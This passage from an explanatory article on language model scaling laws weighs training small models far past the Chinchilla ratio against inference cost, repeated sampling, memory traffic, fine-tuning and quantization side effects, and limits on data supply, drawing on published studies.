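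The result is also sensitive to small changes in the exponents. Sardana and Frankle used 0.336 and 0.283, which de Vries had chosen to match DeepMind's tables better than the printed 0.34 and 0.28. With the printed values, the 13B baseline needs 76 tokens per parameter, the saving falls to about 9% and the break-even point rises to about 1 trillion tokens. With the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the baseline needs 20 tokens per parameter, and the 7B model saves about 28% and breaks even after a third of a trillion tokens. The baseline takes less than half as much compute to train under this fit, so inference makes up more of the total. Correcting the fit therefore strengthens the case for a smaller model in this example, but the break-even point varies threefold between fits, so any single figure is rough.

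The more tokens a developer expects to serve, the smaller the best model for a given quality. To match the quality of a 30B model while serving 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and Frankle's best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much data as the 30B model. Training takes about 29% more compute and inference takes 55% less, which reduces total compute by 28%. When demand is small compared with the training data, there is almost no saving. For a developer who wants the quality of a 7B model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6B model trained on 1.18 times as much data as the 7B model.

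*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach impractical because it requires developers to know demand in advance, and Epoch AI concedes that they don't have the perfect foresight its own argument assumes. But in the example, overestimating demand would waste less compute than underestimating it. If nobody used the 7B model, the developer would have wasted compute equal to 16% of the 13B model's training compute. If demand reached 10 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, a developer who had chosen the 13B model would use almost 60% more compute in total than with the 7B model. A company that expects substantial but uncertain use therefore has good reason to choose a model somewhat smaller than the Chinchilla size.

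A commenter on *Large language models aren't trained enough*, a forum post by Finbarr Timbers, raised a different objection. The commenter argued that what matters for inference is the best finished model that fits the available hardware, and that a developer may get it by training a much larger model and compressing it. Sardana and Frankle's formula can't test this claim because it compares only models that stay the size they were trained at.

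### From operations to money

An operation costs more in inference than in training, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory. Sardana and Frankle therefore measured cost in dollars instead of compute. They assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts, but only 1% in writing answers. They set the average request at 70 tokens of prompt and 215 of output, as in a public collection of a million conversations. They also assumed that inference ran on cheaper chips with the parameters rounded to 8 bits, which partly offset its lower efficiency.

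The best sizes are much smaller under these assumptions. The table compares the models that need the least compute with those that cost the least money, for the same quality and demand.

| Quality of a Chinchilla model with | Tokens served | Size for least compute | Compute saved | Size for least cost | Training tokens for least cost | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B parameters | 200 billion | 5.4B | 2.6% | 2.9B | 0.93 trillion | 34% |
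| 13B parameters | 1 trillion | 8.3B | 8.5% | 4.3B | 3.1 trillion | 49% |
| 30B parameters | 5 trillion | 16.4B | 16% | 8.6B | 12.1 trillion | 58% |
| 70B parameters | 10 trillion | 41.6B | 12% | 21.5B | 27 trillion | 54% |

(The paper prints 430B for the cheapest model in the second row, a slip for 4.3B.)

The case for shrinking a 70B Chinchilla-style model that serves 2 trillion tokens seems much stronger when measured by cost than by compute. The model uses only 1.3% more compute than the model of the same quality that needs the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Inference accounts for about 14% of its operations but roughly two thirds of its cost.

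Most of that 36% comes from the assumed efficiency of 1%. Sardana and Frankle say efficiency can fall as low as 1%, but a busy service can do better by processing many requests together, so that it reads the parameters from memory once for all of them. At 10% efficiency, the same formula gives a gap of only about 2%. The direction of the result is secure because generation is generally less efficient than training, but the savings in the table are near the upper end of what a large provider could expect. The cheapest 70B-quality model would also need about 1,260 training tokens per parameter, or 63 times the Chinchilla ratio. Almost all of DeepMind's runs used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, and Sardana's team later trained 47 models to test higher ratios.

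### Several tries at each question

Sardana and Frankle assume that a model answers each request once. Developers can also have a model try a question many times and keep a correct answer, which gives small models a further advantage because each try takes less compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this in the choice of model size. They set one budget for training and another for inference, and the second determines the number of tries:

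k = C_inference / (2N)

A model of half the size gets twice as many tries. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, its pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaging over questions before applying the formula can overstate the benefit of more tries. A model that always solves one question and never solves another has an average success rate of 50%. The formula gives 75% for two tries, but the correct figure is still 50% because the second try helps with neither question. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled how the chances of success vary between questions as well as their average. Their other method adds a term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla loss equation, so that the predicted loss falls as the number of tries, k, rises.

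They fitted both methods to 106 saved models (checkpoints) with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them, and Roberts and colleagues added 21 overtrained ones. On all eight tasks, a small overtrained model beat the compute-optimal one with the same training and inference budgets. The clearest result on an established test came from LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. A 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% with about 27 tries, while a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3% with the two tries that fit the same inference budget. By the 6ND formula, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21.

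These results show that repeated sampling can change the best size, but they are weak evidence about useful models because several scores are close to zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the other model 0.07%. Roberts and colleagues calculated the scores from the probability each model gave to the exact text of the right answer, so these scores are much lower than ordinary multiple-choice scores, where guessing among four options gives 25%.

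Using pass@k only makes sense if somebody can recognise a correct answer. That is a reasonable assumption for a formal proof or a computer program with automatic tests, but not for LAMBADA, where a user with 27 guesses at a missing word can't tell which is right. Villalobos and Atkinson had already estimated that repeated sampling could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute when answers are easy to check, but only one when they are hard to check.

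The experiments were also very small. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the comparison used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training compute. Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 400,000 times as much. Within the range they could test, the forecasts for overtrained models were too optimistic by 2.8% with the loss method and 8.4% with the accuracy method.

The paper's appendix mislabels some models' tokens per parameter as multiples of the recommended ratio. It lists Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times that ratio, but 290 is roughly its number of tokens per parameter, and the correct multiple is about 14. The figures for Google's Gemma models, 857 and 889, contain the same error and should be about 43 and 44.

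### When memory costs more than parameters

All these calculations assume that the work needed to process a token is proportional to the number of parameters. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that this assumption makes small models look much more efficient than they are on long answers. Each time a model writes a token, its attention layers read the key-value cache, which stores data about all the earlier tokens. The work per token grows as the answer gets longer, so the total grows roughly with the square of the length. When many users are served together, they can share each read of the parameters, but each answer still has its own cache to read.

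The cache shrinks much less than the model does. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs a cache of 3.5 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times the parameters, but its cache for the same text is 8 gigabytes. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%.

Sadhukhan and colleagues added memory traffic to the usual count of operations, weighting the traffic by how much faster a modern chip calculates than it reads memory. They compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming problems. Up to about 14 billion parameters, choosing a larger model was a better use of resources than letting a smaller one write more. Only the 14B and 32B models benefited from answers longer than 10,000 tokens. Counting memory in this way cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor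 of three.

The same threshold appeared when the models made repeated attempts, which directly challenges the forecasts of Roberts and colleagues. A 14B model with fewer tries was more efficient than a smaller one with many. Roberts and colleagues count only the operations for a single token per try and leave out the cache, and they leave a more realistic model of the resources used in inference to future work. The *Kinetics* estimate is more relevant for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per attempt. Sardana and Frankle's simpler count is a better approximation for short answers than for reasoning. Their average request had 215 output tokens, while Sadhukhan and colleagues found that attention uses most of the resources in answers of more than 4,096 tokens.

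The *Kinetics* result limits how small a model should be, but it is not an argument against overtraining. Sadhukhan and colleagues studied finished models and did not examine how long to train them. The 14B model they favour is heavily overtrained, with about 2,500 training tokens per parameter. The threshold falls to 7 billion parameters in a second family of models, and it also depends on the design of the attention mechanism. When they let the models consult only selected parts of the cache, long answers and repeated tries needed far fewer computing resources.

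A larger model can even run faster than a smaller one if it is designed differently. Bian and colleagues measured higher throughput, in tokens per second, for Qwen2.5-1.5B than for Qwen3-0.6B. By changing a model's width and the share of its parameters used for attention, they produced a 3-billion-parameter model with up to 42% higher throughput and slightly better accuracy than Meta's Llama 3.2 design of the same size, when both were trained on the same amount of data.

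## What are the limits and side effects of very long training?

The case for small models assumes that they go on learning far beyond the ratios of tokens to parameters that DeepMind tested.

### Is there a smallest useful size?

De Vries expected a "critical model size" at about 30% of the compute-optimal size. A model that small needs about twice the training compute to match the compute-optimal model's loss, and he thought shrinking it much further would be nearly impossible. He described this as a region of diminishing returns, not a hard threshold.

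The loss equation does contain a hard limit, but at a smaller size. The parameter term, A/N^α, stays the same however much text a model reads. If a model is so small that this term alone equals the larger model's two penalties together, no amount of text can close the gap. De Vries's formula for the extra data puts the limit at

k_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

or about 10% of the compute-optimal size with his coefficients and 15% with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated his trade-off with the corrected values. Halving a model still costs little, but below 30% the price rises much faster than he estimated.

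| Size relative to compute-optimal | Training compute, de Vries's coefficients | Training compute, corrected | Training text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03 times | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| 30% | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 8.9 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 4.6 times | 18.5 times |
| 20% | 5.3 times | 15.4 times | 77 times |

Sardana, Frankle and their co-authors trained 47 models with 151 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained each model on a mixture of web pages and code, without repeating any text. Loss was still falling in the longest runs, and average scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved as it fell. The team found no evidence of a critical model size.

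The evidence is thin at the highest ratios of tokens to parameters. Only the 151-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The next size up stopped at 1,000, the three after that stopped at 250 or 500, and the team trained the 6-billion-parameter model only at 20. The single run at 10,000 also used a batch size six times that of the same model's other runs, because of computing problems.

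A falling loss doesn't show that a small model can match a larger one. According to the equation, a model below the hard limit also keeps improving but never catches up. The corrected coefficients imply that the longest run, with 1.5 trillion tokens, should match a compute-optimal model of about 770 million parameters. The small model is about 20% of that size, well below de Vries's 30%. The experiment is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't contradict his claim that training very small models to a given quality takes an extremely large amount of compute.

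### How reliable are the predictions?

The same 47 runs showed that extra training text can improve a model less than the equation predicts. Sardana and Frankle's team first fitted the equation's coefficients to the 34 runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added the longer runs in stages.

| Runs included | α | β | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 0.17 |
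| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.1 | 35.8 | 0.95 |
| All 47 runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.7 | 138.9 | 1.45 |

The predicted curves became flatter as the team included longer runs. When training tokens increase from 15 billion to 1.5 trillion, the predicted loss falls by about 0.56 with the first set of coefficients and about 0.34 with the last. None of the fits matched the long runs of the 151-million-parameter model well, and the team concluded that the equation is not flexible enough to describe the smallest model and the larger ones together.

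If extra text helps less than the equation predicts, a small model needs more of it to match a larger one, so the best model size is larger and the saving smaller than calculated. The estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is fairly safe, at about 180 tokens per parameter, but the estimate for the cheapest model of 70B quality, at 1,260, is much more doubtful.

The size of the error is hard to judge. An E of 0.17 would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, so 34 runs were probably too few to determine the coefficients, which may explain some of the overestimate. DeepMind's runs were also short, but the corrected fit to them gives a fall of 0.32 for the same increase in text, close to the figure from all 47 runs. This comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different text and model designs.

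At more moderate ratios, predictions can be very good. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that α and β are equal, which lets them write the loss in terms of compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M:

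L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α. Overtraining raises the loss for a given amount of compute, but the part of the loss above E still shrinks at the same rate as compute grows. Sardana and Frankle's team saw nearly the same pattern between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this equation to only five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. Their prediction for the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 0.7%, though that model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. Including one long run in the fit probably helped. An error of 0.7% can still matter when choosing a model size, because the estimated gap in loss between LLaMA-7B and a compute-optimal model with the same training compute was also under 1%.

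They could also predict the overtrained model's average error rate on 17 benchmarks to within 3.6%. Predictions for single benchmarks were much worse. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the prediction for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text.

### Fine-tuning after a long run

After a model's main training run, developers usually fine-tune it before people use it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that fine-tuning can cancel the benefit of a longer main run. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each one on a set of conversations with an assistant.

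Springer and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, a model improved all the way to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It was no better than a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this "catastrophic overtraining", which overstates a loss of 2% or 3%.

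The decline began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. The experiments don't show whether the ratio alone determines when the decline starts. If it does, a model of that size would start to decline at roughly 17 trillion tokens, fewer than the 22 trillion used for K2-Horizon 7B.

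Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its parameters. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed strength to the trained parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the noisy version also improves. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and further training makes the noisy version worse.

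Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower rate does less damage but can leave the model worse at the new task. With the rate tuned for each of six tasks, long training eventually harmed general text prediction for four of the tasks and performance on the task itself for two.

A later study, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes more of the harm to the learning-rate schedule. Rofin and colleagues measured how strongly small random changes to the parameters altered the predictions of several open models. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, this sensitivity stayed level while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the developers lowered the rate near the end of training. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and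 most of their models had only 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

The learning-rate schedule may not be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer run spends more steps at a low rate, so the two explanations overlap. They also lead to similar advice. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate at which the model still learns the new task, and they suggest lowering the rate for a shorter period in the main run, or not at all.

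These side effects don't mean that a developer should return to the Chinchilla ratio. Springer and colleagues compared one model with itself at different stages, while a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a small overtrained model and a larger one. Roberts and colleagues compared small overtrained models with larger ones after fine-tuning them on three sets of science questions. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, but still far above Chinchilla's. On SciQ, one of the three sets, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8%, while a compute-optimal model with 347 million parameters scored 57.6%. Both had the same budgets for training and for repeated tries. But the models were tested only on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for, so the scores don't show how much they forgot about other tasks.

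### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantization means rounding a model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits to store. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 at 4 bits. A quantized model also generates text faster, because the chip has less data to fetch for each token. Small overtrained models are candidates for quantization because developers often want to run them on phones and laptops. But rounding changes the parameters, so it may do more harm after a long training run.

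Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found exactly this in models of 30 million to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They described the increase in loss from rounding a finished model to P bits as

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_P)

where C_T and the three γ values are constants fitted to the results. The exponents of D and N were similar, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. For a model that will be quantized, there is therefore a point beyond which more training makes the final version worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar trend in the Pythia models, where the damage grew as D^0.53, or by about 45% for each doubling of the training text.

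Tests on larger released models suggest that the amount of text matters less than these formulas imply. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tested six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, by quantizing hundreds of saved versions to 3 and 4 bits. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization rose early in training, then stayed almost level for about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the learning rate fell, as forgetting did in the study by Rofin and colleagues.

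They checked this by training a 160-million-parameter model and lowering the learning rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. The damage was about the same each time. They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate declines gradually over the whole run, the damage grew noticeably with more text. With a constant rate and a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

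The study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues is the better guide to current models, because it covers models that people use and varies the learning rate schedule separately from the amount of text. In that study, a higher learning rate reduced the damage from rounding, and so did averaging the parameters of several saved versions of a model. Skipping the final decline in the learning rate would leave the unrounded model somewhat worse, since that is when its loss falls most clearly.

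### When text runs short

Overtraining uses a great deal of text, and the supply grows slowly. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3%, while the compute used for training grows fourfold.

One answer is to train on the same text several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula in which each repetition helps less than the one before but never does harm. But when Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of web text, too many passes harmed it by causing overfitting. Eight passes worked best for their two smaller models and four for their two larger ones.

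Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorising, allowed twice as many passes over the text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, results on the same text kept improving as models grew, even at 1.4 billion parameters, or seven for every training token. Combining several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited compute, their best method would need about a fifth of the text to match the standard one.

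These experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens of distinct text, so they provide little evidence about repeating trillions. Inference costs favour smaller models, but the experiments show that a shortage of text favours larger ones. This is consistent with the loss equation, from which Educating Silicon calculated that a model twice the compute-optimal size needs only 57% as much text to reach the same loss, with 15% more training compute.

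Distillation can reconcile the two aims, because users don't have to run the large model that gets the most out of the text. Kim and colleagues trained eight models of 300 million parameters each, had the group generate new text, and then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model of that size, with an eighth of the group's parameters.

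Kim and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of training, which here includes training eight teacher models and generating text with them. For a developer starting from nothing, that cost could outweigh the savings from a small model. It matters less to a company that already has a large flagship model, because the company can spread the cost of the teacher over every small model it trains.
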